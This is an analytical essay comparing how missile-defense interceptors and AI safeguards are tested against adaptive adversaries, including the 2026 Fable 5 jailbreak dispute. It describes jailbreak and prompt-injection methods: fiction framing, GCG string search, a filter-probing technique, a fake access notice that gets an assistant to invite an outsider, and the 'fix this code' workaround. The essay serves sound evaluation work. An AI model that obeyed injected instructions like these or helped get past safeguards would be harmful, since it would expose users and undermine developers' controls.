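# Testing safeguards against adaptive adversaries: evidence from missile defense and AI

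## Why a safeguard's strength depends on who attacks it

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop or detect a harmful act. Examples include an interceptor rocket that destroys a warhead in space and a program that screens the requests people type into an AI model. The usual way to test equipment before relying on it is to expose it to the conditions it will meet and count the failures. This works for weather and wear. The height of next year's flood, for example, does not depend on where the builders left the levee low, so if engineers sample past floods fairly, the failure rate in the sample is a decent guide to future failures.

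An *adaptive adversary* is an opponent who learns how a safeguard works or responds and changes the attack to suit. Such an opponent looks for the safeguard's weakest point, and looks again if the defenders strengthen it. How strong a safeguard is therefore depends on who is attacking it. The same filter can be nearly perfect against people who copy old tricks from a forum and useless against a patient specialist.

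Americans have argued since the 1980s over whether flight tests of missile defenses account for how much a defense's strength depends on who attacks it. Researchers now have much the same argument about the defenses around large language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots and software agents.

### Average and worst case

In a *scripted test*, the defender largely knows the attack beforehand. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes a typical American flight test as one in which the defense knows what the target is, what decoys will accompany it, and when and from which direction it will arrive. The closest AI equivalent is the *static attack set*, a fixed collection of known attacks that researchers reuse to test different defenses, often prompts that once worked on an earlier model. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker tailors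 the attack to the particular defense, usually by repeatedly trying an attack and revising it based on the results.

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let A be the set of attacks that an opponent could mount with the knowledge, money and time available. For each attack a in A, let s(a) be the probability that it gets past the safeguard. A static test takes a list of attacks a₁, …, aₙ and estimates

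average success = [s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] / n.

Security against an opponent who searches well depends on a different quantity:

worst-case success = the largest value of s(a) for any a in A.

If the list comes from A, the average can't exceed the worst case and may be far below it. Averages work well enough for floods because the frequency of each hazard, p(a), doesn't change when engineers improve the safeguard. The expected failure rate is the sum of p(a) × s(a). An opponent, however, chooses the frequencies. Once the defender blocks a popular attack, the opponent uses it less and shifts to attacks that still work.

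Suppose there are 100 types of attack, and a filter always stops 99 of them and never stops the last. A test that tries each type equally often gives this filter a score of 99%. That score is accurate for an attacker who picks a type blindly and has one attempt, since the chance of getting through is 1%. An attacker who can try the types one by one and see which fail needs about 50 attempts on average, and at most 100, to find the one that works, and then succeeds every time. A second filter that stops every type 99% of the time, at random, gets the same score. An attacker who makes 100 attempts against it has a 63% chance of at least one success, but never finds a method that works reliably. The score alone doesn't distinguish the two filters. If the testers had left the hundredth type off their list, the first filter would have scored 100%.

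Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defense should be judged by how well it withstands the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to its design and has no artificial limit on computing power. They would not call a defense secure just because breaking it takes a cluster of graphics processors 24 hours. They attacked twelve published defenses this way and got through most of them more than 90% of the time, whereas the original tests had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

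Testing against adaptive attackers is the right standard for anyone who claims that a defense is robust, but it is stricter than some decisions require. If a company's abusers mostly copy old attacks, a filter that stops those attacks does protect it, and the filter's score on a fixed set of known attacks is a fair estimate of how much. It is a mistake to use that score to estimate protection against a determined opponent.

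Nobody can measure the worst case directly, since that would mean trying everything in A. An adaptive test measures the success rate of the best attack the testers found, and the true worst case is at least that bad. One reliable break therefore shows that the safeguard is weak against anybody with the testers' means, but a long run of failed attacks could mean either that the safeguard was strong or that the testers were not very good.

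### Hitting a warhead in space

An intercontinental ballistic missile flies for roughly 30 minutes, and its engines burn only at the start. During this *boost phase*, the missile climbs slowly and its flame is bright. Aerospace America, a magazine for aerospace engineers, reports that experts consider this the best time to shoot, all else being equal. Other conditions are seldom equal, however, because the defender needs a weapon close to the launch site within minutes. In the *midcourse phase*, the warhead coasts through space. The *terminal phase* begins when the warhead reenters the atmosphere. The Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon body that develops missile defenses, notes that this phase is very short.

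Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the US system against long-range missiles, intercepts them in the middle phase of flight. Its interceptors stand in silos in Alaska and California. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, each interceptor consists of a multi-stage booster and a "kill vehicle" that the booster carries out of the atmosphere. The kill vehicle holds no explosive and destroys the warhead by colliding with it, a method known as *hit-to-kill*. A warhead from an intercontinental missile travels at about 7 kilometers per second, so a collision with even a small mass is enough to destroy it. Earlier American interceptors carried nuclear warheads, whose radiation could disable a target without a direct hit. Hit-to-kill avoids the nuclear explosion but removes that margin for error.

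Radars and other sensors on the ground steer the interceptor toward a cluster of objects: the warhead, spent parts of the missile, and whatever the attacker has added. The kill vehicle then homes in by itself. As Spinardi explains, it compares the infrared signatures of the objects in view, and an algorithm picks one to hit. Telling the warhead from decoys and debris is called *discrimination*. It is difficult in space because there is no air to slow anything down, so a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same kind of path. Decoys may therefore work best in the midcourse phase, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. During reentry, drag would slow the balloon far more than the warhead, making them distinguishable, but by then little time remains to shoot.

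How well a kill vehicle can discriminate between a warhead and decoys depends partly on the opponent. A test can accurately reproduce physical conditions such as gravity and closing speed. But the opponent decides what to pack beside the warhead, perhaps after studying how the kill vehicle selects its target. A flight test with an easily recognized decoy, or with none, as in most GMD tests up to 2008, can show that the guidance works but provides little evidence about discrimination.

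A test against a simple target is not necessarily a bad test. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2022), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, distinguishes *developmental* tests, which check that engineers have built a design correctly, from *operational* tests, which show whether soldiers can use it to accomplish the mission under realistic conditions. A developer who does not yet know whether the kill vehicle can hit anything has good reason to keep the target simple. The problem arises when officials cite success in a developmental test as proof that the system would work under realistic conditions.

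### The layers around an AI model

AI developers usually combine several safeguards. In *refusal training*, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals so that it learns to decline such requests. Some developers also add known attacks to the training examples. Developers also use *classifiers*, which are separate models that label text as allowed or harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, and can cut it off partway through if it runs while the main model is still writing.

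*Monitors* track a user's behavior across many conversations, or the actions of an AI agent (a model that can use tools, for instance to send email or edit files), and flag suspicious cases for a person or another program to act on. They can detect patterns that no single message would reveal, though sometimes only after the damage is done.

Attacks on these layers come in two main kinds, which differ in who the attacker is. In a *jailbreak*, the user attacks, to get the model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. One common method is to wrap a request for dangerous instructions in fiction, for example by presenting it as research for a spy thriller. In a *prompt injection*, someone else targets the user by hiding instructions in material that the AI system will read, such as a web page, an email or a chat message, and the system follows them as if they came from the user. One injection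 that Nasr and colleagues reproduce imitated a notice about access policy in a company's chat system. According to the notice, the AI assistant had to complete a one-time credential check before continuing with the user's request, but the "check" consisted of inviting an outsider to the workspace and adding that person to a channel.

Injection and jailbreak tests also need different scoring. The tester can often score an injection test by looking up a fact, such as whether the agent sent the invitation, but somebody has to read the answer from a jailbreak test and decide whether it was harmful.

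### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Missile defense and AI safeguards both have to sort harmful things from harmless ones after an opponent has changed how they look. A missile defense has to find a warhead among balloons, and an AI safeguard has to find a request for a weapon recipe among requests from novelists. Either could stop every threat by stopping everything, but that is impractical. An interceptor cost about $70 million in 2012, so the defender cannot fire at every object in the sky, and a chatbot that refused every request would be useless.

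Nobody in either field can prove on paper that the safeguard works. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) observes that nobody can formally analyze or quantify the security of language models under any current approach to protecting them, whether training against known attacks or adding external detectors. Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) has never faced a real attack. In both fields, the case for the safeguard therefore depends heavily on tests, and the people who design those tests often have a stake in the result.

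The cost of testing differs greatly between missile defense and AI. A successful GMD intercept test in December 2008 cost more than $210 million, and a failed one in December 2010 cost at least $331 million including the investigation, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *How Much Do GMD Tests Cost?* (2012). The May 2017 intercept cost $244 million, according to Arms Control Association's *Anti-Missile System Destroys ICBM Target*. Other missile defense systems are cheaper to test. Between March 2017 and September 2020, the Missile Defense Agency reported costs to Congress for 32 flight tests of all kinds, which averaged about $56 million each, including interceptors, based on GAO's figures.

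GMD tests are rare because they are expensive. *Missile Defense in Trouble?*, a National Interest article on a GAO review, reports an average of less than one a year, and the program had made 21 intercept attempts by the end of 2023. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency plans testing opportunities at least quarterly for the wider missile-defense system, but he did not promise a GMD intercept every three months (Collins, 2026).

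A standard automated attack on language models, called GCG, searches for a short string of text that makes a model comply. According to Nasr and colleagues, a run takes 500 steps with 512 queries at each step, or 256,000 queries to tune one string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled human attackers cost more and often do better, but even a large contest among them costs far less than a rocket launch. Missile testers can argue that they cannot afford to try many attacks, but AI developers mostly cannot make that argument.

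The attacker enjoys the same low prices. Anyone with an account can practice on the AI product itself, and every refusal is a hint about what to change. A government planning a missile attack on the United States cannot rehearse against GMD. It has to guess how its decoys will look to the kill vehicle, and it finds out on the day. It adapts all the same, at the drawing board. Collins testified that adversaries emphasize the ability to penetrate missile defenses when they design new missiles. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, warns that threats are developing faster than the targets and threat models that testers use to imitate them. (Defenses against shorter-range missiles are an exception to the rule about rehearsal: Iran has fired at them in several large barrages since April 2024.)

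AI developers can repair their safeguards faster than missile defenders can. A developer who sees a new jailbreak can adjust a classifier within hours. Two years after the failure of December 2010, the Missile Defense Agency had yet to fly the repaired kill vehicle against a target and planned to do so in the summer of 2013. But quick repairs also make test results go out of date sooner. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without saying so, which leaves outsiders unsure which version they have tested. A patch aimed at known prompts also raises the score on any static test set that contains them, even if it doesn't stop reworded versions.

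Physics also helps the missile defender by limiting A. A missile can lift only so much, and everything it releases has to obey the same laws of motion. Researchers who attacked image classifiers used to work within a limit too, typically a rule that they could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Attacks on language models usually have no such limit, because any text might work. A tester therefore cannot search A thoroughly and has to decide which parts are worth searching.

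The count of successes is also less certain in AI than in missile defense. A kill vehicle either hits the warhead or misses it, but someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, and researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues describe how a defense that filters outputs with a model much like the judge can earn a nearly perfect score, because the judge also mistakes for harmless the harmful answers that the filter misses.

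## Stating the claim and the opponent before the test

The significance of an attack that gets past a safeguard depends on what the safeguard was supposed to do and against whom. Testers should write both down before they start. Otherwise, each side will pick the definition that suits it, as happened in June 2026 when the US government and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about a jailbreak.

### What the safeguard is supposed to do

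If a developer claims that a safeguard *blocks* harmful acts, testers measure the share of attacks that succeed. A developer who claims that it *delays* attackers or *raises their costs* accepts that a persistent opponent will eventually get through, so testers measure how many hours or dollars a particular kind of attacker needs for a first success. If the developer claims that it *detects* attacks, testers measure both the share detected and the time until the alarm, because an alarm that comes after the damage may help catch the culprit but doesn't protect the victim.

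The same result can be a failure under one claim and a success under another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how hard it is to jailbreak the leading AI models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time AISI's testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although they eventually broke every system. These results would refute a developer's claim to block jailbreaks but could support a claim to make them take longer, since the time rose 42-fold for some models.

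A claim also has to cover what the safeguard must let through, so testers should report how often a filter blocks harmless requests as well as how often it blocks harmful ones.

### The opponent, item by item

A *threat model* describes who the opponent is and what they can do. Eight items cover most cases: goal, knowledge of the design, access, feedback, skill, money, time and number of tries.

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. Someone who wants to break into one neglected server needs much less help from an AI model than someone who wants the model to plan and run a whole intrusion.

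Access means which parts of the system the attacker can use. One attacker may have only a chat window, another a programming interface that accepts thousands of automated requests, and a third the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behavior. Davies found that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Feedback is what the attacker learns from a failed try. Even a run of bare refusals can help the attacker. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes a method that AISI developed in February 2026. The attacker adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get past the filter. The share that gets through serves as a score, which the attacker raises by improving the attack text while gradually removing the distortions. A threat model should therefore not assume that an attacker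 who sees only refusals is severely handicapped.

Skill, money and time partly substitute for one another, since a novice with money can hire an expert and one with time can learn. They still need separate entries. Davies's figure of 7 hours, for example, is for specialists, and doesn't show how long a beginner would take or whether one would ever succeed.

The number of tries an opponent gets matters because small chances of success add up. The description of the opponent should also include the consequences of a failed try, since a jailbreaker whose account is closed can often open another, but a government whose missile is shot down has already started a war.

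### What the opponent knows

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as *Kerckhoffs's principle*, was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon restated the idea in 1949 as the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used".

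A test against an attacker who knows the design gives a result that will still hold if the design leaks. This matters because many people know a design and it stays in service for years. Designers also tend to overrate their own secrets, and an army that loses one may never find out.

AI developers publish much of their design anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models at the center of the June dispute explains that a probe screens all traffic by looking at the model's internal activity and passes suspicious conversations to a separate classifier. An attacker who has read this still lacks the weights of both filters, which are the closest thing to a key. But they work poorly as a key because attackers can learn how a classifier behaves by using it.

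A weaker assumption is defensible when the opponent can't probe the safeguard, or when the defenders can replace the secret faster than the opponent can exploit it. GMD partly meets the first condition, since a foreign government can't rehearse against it and probably doesn't know exactly how the kill vehicle chooses among objects. But that government does know that the kill vehicle looks for infrared radiation, which is enough for some attacks.

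If possible, testers should run the test both with attackers who know the safeguard's design and with attackers who don't. Suppose that attackers succeed 60% of the time when they know the design and 5% of the time when they don't. Most of the protection then depends on the design staying secret, and anyone who relies on the safeguard can ask how long that will last.

### What an emerging missile state could build

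For 25 years, critics and supporters of GMD have argued about what a country such as North Korea could add to its first long-range missiles to defeat the defense.

The physics favors the attacker. Gravity pulls on an object in proportion to its mass, and acceleration is force divided by mass, so the mass cancels out. At a distance r from the Earth's center, everything accelerates at GM/r², where M is the mass of the Earth and G is the gravitational constant. Drag, by contrast, does depend on mass. It slows an object at a rate of

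ρv²CA / 2m,

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape, A the frontal area and m the mass. In space ρ is practically zero and the whole term vanishes. A 1-kilogram balloon and a 1,000-kilogram warhead released together at the same speed then travel side by side. During reentry, a balloon of the warhead's size and shape slows 1,000 times as sharply.

The defender can judge objects only by their appearance, such as their size, shape, temperature and how they spin or wobble. Building decoys that look just like the warhead is hard. It is easier to disguise the warhead as a decoy, a method known as *anti-simulation*. The attacker puts the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and releases it among many empty ones.

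In April 2000, eleven scientists and engineers led by the physicist Andrew Sessler analyzed this idea in *Countermeasures*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The balloons need not be identical, because if each has a different shape and temperature, the one holding the warhead doesn't stand out. An attacker can control much of a balloon's temperature in sunlight by choosing its coating, and can use a small heater to imitate the warmth of a warhead. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the kill vehicle's algorithm, because the attack removes the differences that any algorithm would need.

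Sessler and colleagues analyzed two other countermeasures in the same detail. In one, the attacker divides a biological or chemical payload among a hundred or more small bomblets and releases them soon after the missile's engines stop, which gives the defense far too many targets. In the other, the attacker encloses a nuclear warhead in a shroud cooled to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen. At that temperature, a surface gives off about a million times less infrared radiation at a wavelength of 10 micrometers than at room temperature, so the kill vehicle would detect the warhead too late to steer into it. The group concluded that any state able to build a long-range missile and its warhead could also build countermeasures that would defeat the planned system, even with all the system's radars and satellites in place.

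US intelligence agencies had already judged, in their National Intelligence Estimate of September 1999, that countries such as North Korea and Iran could have countermeasures based on available technology, including simple balloon decoys, by the time they flight-tested their missiles. In 2025 the American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, published *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, which focused on an attack by North Korea. It described the countermeasures problem as unresolved, with many of the main difficulties expected to last through the 15 years it considered and probably longer.

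The Missile Defense Agency replies that it designs and tests the system against the threats it expects, based on intelligence, and that outsiders don't know the classified details. This reply has some merit. Sketching a countermeasure is much easier than building one that inflates properly in space after a violent launch. Britain, which had far more experience than North Korea, spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a package of decoys and other improvements meant to get its submarine missiles past the defenses around Moscow. Chevaline faced a different problem, though, because Moscow's interceptors carried nuclear warheads and didn't need a direct hit. If the agency had to test against everything that physics permits, it would also learn little about which improvements to buy.

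The weak point of the reply is the word "expects", because what an opponent builds depends on the defense it faces. A country has little reason to develop anti-simulation balloons until there is an interceptor to fool, so what it has flown so far will tend to understate what it could fly. The agency's approach is sound for a claim about the threats seen to date. But the agency would need to test against what the opponent could have built several years from now to claim that GMD would protect the country in a war at that time.

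### Setting the opponent's level by experiment

Around 2000, the Pentagon tested what an opponent with limited means could build by having people try to build it. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, the Missile Defense Agency's predecessor, ran a Countermeasures Hands-On Program in which small teams with modest budgets used openly available information and materials to build the sort of countermeasures a less advanced state might attempt. Because the teams had to make hardware, the program also tested missile defense supporters' argument that countermeasures are easy on paper but hard in practice.

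A successful trial of this kind should raise the assumed skill of the opponent, but a failed one should not lower it by much. If a small team builds a working decoy in a few months, nobody can still claim that the task is beyond a country with a missile industry. If the team fails, it may have had too few people or the wrong idea. The team is also an imperfect match for the real opponent, since each side has advantages. American engineers can buy better parts and get advice more easily, but North Korean engineers may have hundreds of colleagues and ten years to work.

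AI developers can run this kind of trial far more cheaply. They can give teams of novices, professional programmers and jailbreak specialists the same budget and time, and record what each team achieves. The threat model is then based on measured skill instead of guesses about what "sophisticated actors" can do.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

An AI safeguard has to cover thousands of harmful requests, so it can fail on one and still work on the rest. A *universal* jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole range of harmful requests, while a *narrow* jailbreak works on only one or a few. The difference matters because a serious attack usually takes several steps, and an attacker who gets help with only one must still complete the others.

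The definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be or what counts as harmful. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Its example is "Do Anything Now", an early prompt that made ChatGPT answer almost anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) uses the term for a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A method that unlocked every kind of hacking help but nothing else would clearly be universal in Anthropic's sense, but might not be for a reader who took "Do Anything Now" as the standard.

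These choices determine what can refute a developer's claim. If the claim is that no harmful request gets through, a single success refutes it. If the claim is that no universal jailbreak exists, a critic can find many narrow ones without refuting it, because the developer can reply that each one isn't broad enough. That reply may be fair every time, but it becomes suspicious if nobody specified in advance how broad a jailbreak would have to be to count.

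### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with additional safeguards. When its classifiers flag a request about hacking, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead.

Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got around these safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

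The fullest outside account of the technique is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review the Amazon paper. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. The model refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then turned its output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

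Nobody seriously disputed these facts. The parties disagreed about which claim they bore on.

Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, since defenders need a model to find, fix and test flaws. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses. Anthropic accepted that the researchers had found a potential jailbreak but called it narrow, and said that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Officials saw a threat to national security. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as such a threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly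 the administration's AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

The dispute involved at least three claims. The first is that Fable 5 refuses to look for flaws in code, which Amazon's researchers refuted with a three-word prompt. The second is that Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from other public models. The evidence supports Anthropic on this, although most of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert it had consulted. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the export controls, but Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't yet read the Amazon paper. The third claim is that no universal jailbreak exists, which a trick that gets a model to repair code can neither prove nor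 disprove.

Other findings bore more directly on the third claim. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's own report, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic said on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if AISI's method covered too few kinds of request to count as universal, but readers can't check that without a stated threshold.

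Anthropic clarified some of this after the event. The government removed the controls on June 30, and the company brought Fable 5 back the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the classifiers block many probably innocent requests as a safety margin, and that a jailbreak is minor if it only gets requests within this margin through. In a further post, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing simple flaws. Looking for flaws that other models can already find is in the low-risk group, while writing exploits is in a high-risk group that the classifiers should block. Read literally, these categories make the one exploit demonstration a failure of the safeguard, but Anthropic counts it as minor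 because weaker models could do the same.

The post also proposes a scale for rating a jailbreak's severity, with four components: how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first component gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same output today would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale is reasonable as a measure of harm, but its ratings depend on what rival models can do, which changes from month to month. A claim that uses the scale therefore needs a date and a list of the models used for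 comparison.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

Anthropic's system card summed up the evidence at launch by saying that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Though honest, this claim can't be tested because it doesn't say what counts as breaking the safeguards or for whom it is difficult. The card's figures are also open to dispute. In one set of hacking tasks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. Whether that counts as blocking depends on how much useful work the model had done by then.

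A testable version starts with the opponent. The entries below, like the numbers in the claim that follows, are invented for illustration.

| Item | Assumed opponent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain working help with hacking tasks that other public models cannot do |
| Knowledge | Everything Anthropic has published about the safeguards, but no weights |
| Access | Ordinary paid accounts, including the programming interface |
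| Feedback | Full answers, plus the notice users get when a classifier blocks a request |
| Skill | Two professional security testers and one experienced jailbreaker |
| Money | $50,000 |
| Time | 30 days |
| Tries | No limit until Anthropic closes the account, then up to 20 new accounts |

The claim itself could read as follows:

> No single method this opponent uses against Fable 5, with the classifiers in use on July 1, 2026, will complete 10 or more of 40 listed hacking tasks. All methods together will complete no more than two tasks. When the opponent completes a task, Anthropic will close the account within 24 hours at least nine times out of ten. The classifiers will block at most 2% of a fixed sample of ordinary coding requests.

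The first sentence sets the threshold for a universal jailbreak, and the second limits narrow ones. The third covers detection, and the last prevents the developer from meeting the others by refusing everything. Before the test, someone other than the developer chooses the 40 tasks from the prohibited and high-risk groups, tries them on a named list of public models, and replaces any task that one of those models completes.

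Under this claim, Amazon's finding would not count, since weaker models could do everything it showed. If those models had been unable to reproduce the exploit demonstration, it would have counted as one of the two permitted failures. A government that considers any exploit writing unacceptable could remove the comparison with other models and set the limit at zero, and the same demonstration would then refute the claim. Anthropic and the government might still have disagreed about which version to adopt, but they could have argued about it before the release.

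The claim names a version of the classifiers because developers change what they intend to block. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 allows some vulnerability discovery that Fable 5 was supposed to block, so an answer that counted as a failure in June could be correct behavior in the newer model.

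## How missile-defense flight tests came to be scripted

American missile-defense officials have seldom stated such a precise claim before a flight test. More often, developers tested whether an interceptor could hit a target that was easy to find, and politicians then treated a hit as proof that the system could defend the country. After a successful test in July 2001, Senate Republican leader Trent Lott declared that the testers had "hit a bullet with a bullet" and that the technology worked. Gronlund, Wright and Young (2001) replied in *An Assessment of the Intercept Test Program* that all four intercept tests up to then had been essentially repeats of one another. The three worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the program, but much of their evidence came from Pentagon briefings.

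### A heated target in 1984

In June 1984 an Army interceptor collided with a mock warhead above the Pacific. This was the last of four flights in the Homing Overlay Experiment, the first attempt to destroy a long-range missile's warhead by collision alone. Spinardi records that only this flight fully succeeded. The interceptor unfolded a metal frame about 4 meters across before impact, which made it more likely to hit the target.

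In 1993 the New York Times reported allegations that officials had rigged the 1984 test. GAO, Congress's auditor, investigated and published its findings the next year. The Pentagon had prepared a deception for the early flights. If the interceptor passed close to the target, a charge would blow up the target so that Soviet observers would mistake a miss for a hit. The interceptor missed by too much for this to work, and the Pentagon dropped the plan before the fourth flight. GAO concluded that the 1984 hit was real and that the interceptor had homed in on the target with its own infrared sensor.

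But the Army had also made the target easier to see. It heated the mock warhead before launch and turned it side-on to the interceptor, which together more than doubled the infrared signal. That was defensible in an experiment meant to find out whether hit-to-kill was possible at all. The Pentagon hadn't told Congress, though, so Congress had to decide what to fund next without knowing how easy the target had been.

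A follow-on program hit its target in one of two flights in 1991 and 1992, bringing the record to two hits in six.

### The fly-bys and the TRW dispute

In the mid-1990s the Clinton administration agreed to demonstrate a national missile defense within about three years, so that it could deploy one within another three if necessary. The program began with two fly-bys, in June 1997 and January 1998. In each, a kill vehicle flew past a mock warhead and decoys and recorded how they looked to its sensor. It was not meant to hit anything. The decoys included balloons of several sizes and cones shaped like the warhead.

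Boeing and Raytheon had built competing kill vehicles, and the aerospace company TRW had written the software that Boeing's used to tell warheads from decoys. Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked on it, sued TRW in 1996, alleging that the company had exaggerated what the software could do. After the 1997 fly-by, the contractors reported that the software had picked out the warhead. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the data and wrote to the White House in May 2000 that the sensor could not reliably tell warheads from decoys.

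Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that each object appears to the kill vehicle's sensors as only a point of light until a second or two before impact, when it is too late to change course. Even an advanced kill vehicle that could accelerate sideways at four times the acceleration of gravity would move only about 20 meters in one second, while the objects may be hundreds of meters or several kilometers apart. The software therefore has to compare each point's brightness in several infrared bands, and how that brightness fluctuates, with *reference data*, a stored prediction of how each object should look, and search for a unique match.

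A team of outside experts reviewed TRW's software for the Pentagon in 1998 and judged it well designed. But the team used data that TRW had already processed, and GAO concluded in 2002 that the review neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim about the fly-by. Even if the claim was true, the software had succeeded with a good description of the objects in advance. In a real attack, the attacker would decide how the objects look and would have strong reason to keep that secret.

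The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization, which became the Missile Defense Agency in 2002, then used fewer and simpler decoys in the intercept tests. Critics such as Postol thought it did so because the kill vehicle couldn't handle the realistic ones. Wright reports that the kill vehicle did fail to distinguish some objects from the warhead in the fly-bys, and that the difficult decoys never appeared in the later tests. Major General Willie Nance, who managed the program, said openly that the tests were "not stressing discrimination tests" and that their main purpose was to demonstrate hit-to-kill.

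These explanations are compatible. A manager who wants to test the collision has good reason to leave out decoys that might prevent it. But the organization had removed the attacks that its own data suggested would work, so a high score afterwards could provide little evidence that the system could tell warheads from decoys.

### The flight record

The table draws on Wright and Spinardi for GMD and its direct predecessor up to 2017.

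| Date | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 1997, Jan. 1998 | Balloons and warhead-shaped cones | Fly-bys, no intercept attempted |
| Oct. 1999 | One large balloon | Hit |
| Jan. 2000 | One large balloon | Miss: infrared sensor not cold enough |
| July 2000 | One large balloon, which failed to inflate | Miss: kill vehicle stayed attached to its booster |
| July and Dec. 2001 | One slightly smaller balloon | Two hits |
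| March and Oct. 2002 | One large balloon, two small ones | Two hits |
| Dec. 2002 | Never reached | Failure: kill vehicle stayed attached |
| Dec. 2004 | Never reached | Failure: interceptor did not launch (computer timing) |
| Feb. 2005 | Never reached | Failure: interceptor did not launch (silo equipment) |
| Sept. 2006 | None | Glancing hit |
| Sept. 2007 | None | Hit |
| Dec. 2008 | Planned, but did not deploy | Hit |
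| Jan. and Dec. 2010 | Planned | Two misses: kill vehicle faults |
| July 2013 | Planned | Failure: kill vehicle stayed attached |
| June 2014 | Apparently two | Hit |
| May 2017 | Apparently one | Hit |

The Missile Defense Agency counts 10 successes in 18 intercept attempts. Wright counts nine, because the interceptor in a 2006 test struck only a glancing blow and didn't destroy the warhead.

The agency ran two more tests by the end of 2023. In March 2019 it fired two interceptors at a single target of intercontinental range. The first hit the mock warhead, and the second hit one of the remaining objects. In December 2023 an interceptor hit an intermediate-range target after releasing its kill vehicle earlier than usual. The total is 21 attempts if the two interceptors fired in 2019 are counted separately.

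The hit rate doesn't show that no GMD interceptor hit a target with decoys around it between October 2002 and June 2014. None of the failures in the table happened simply because the kill vehicle chose the wrong object. Supporters can take this as evidence that the real problem was hardware, which engineers can fix. But we would also expect this result if the decoys were so easy to distinguish from the target that they couldn't cause a failure.

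### What the simplifications left untested

In the early tests, the mock warhead carried a satellite-navigation receiver and a radio beacon that reported its position. Developers used them because no suitable radar was in position to track the warhead early in flight, and because the control software couldn't yet handle a cluster of objects. In July 2001, according to Gronlund and colleagues, the beacon let the system predict the collision point to within about 400 meters before launching the interceptor. In a real attack, the radars might locate only the cluster, which could be tens of kilometers across.

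This matters because the kill vehicle has to correct any remaining error by moving sideways. In the July 2001 test, it picked out the warhead 31 seconds before impact. Correcting an error of 400 meters in that time requires a sideways speed of about 13 meters per second. Correcting one of 10 kilometers would require more than 320 meters per second, and the test did not include a maneuver of that kind.

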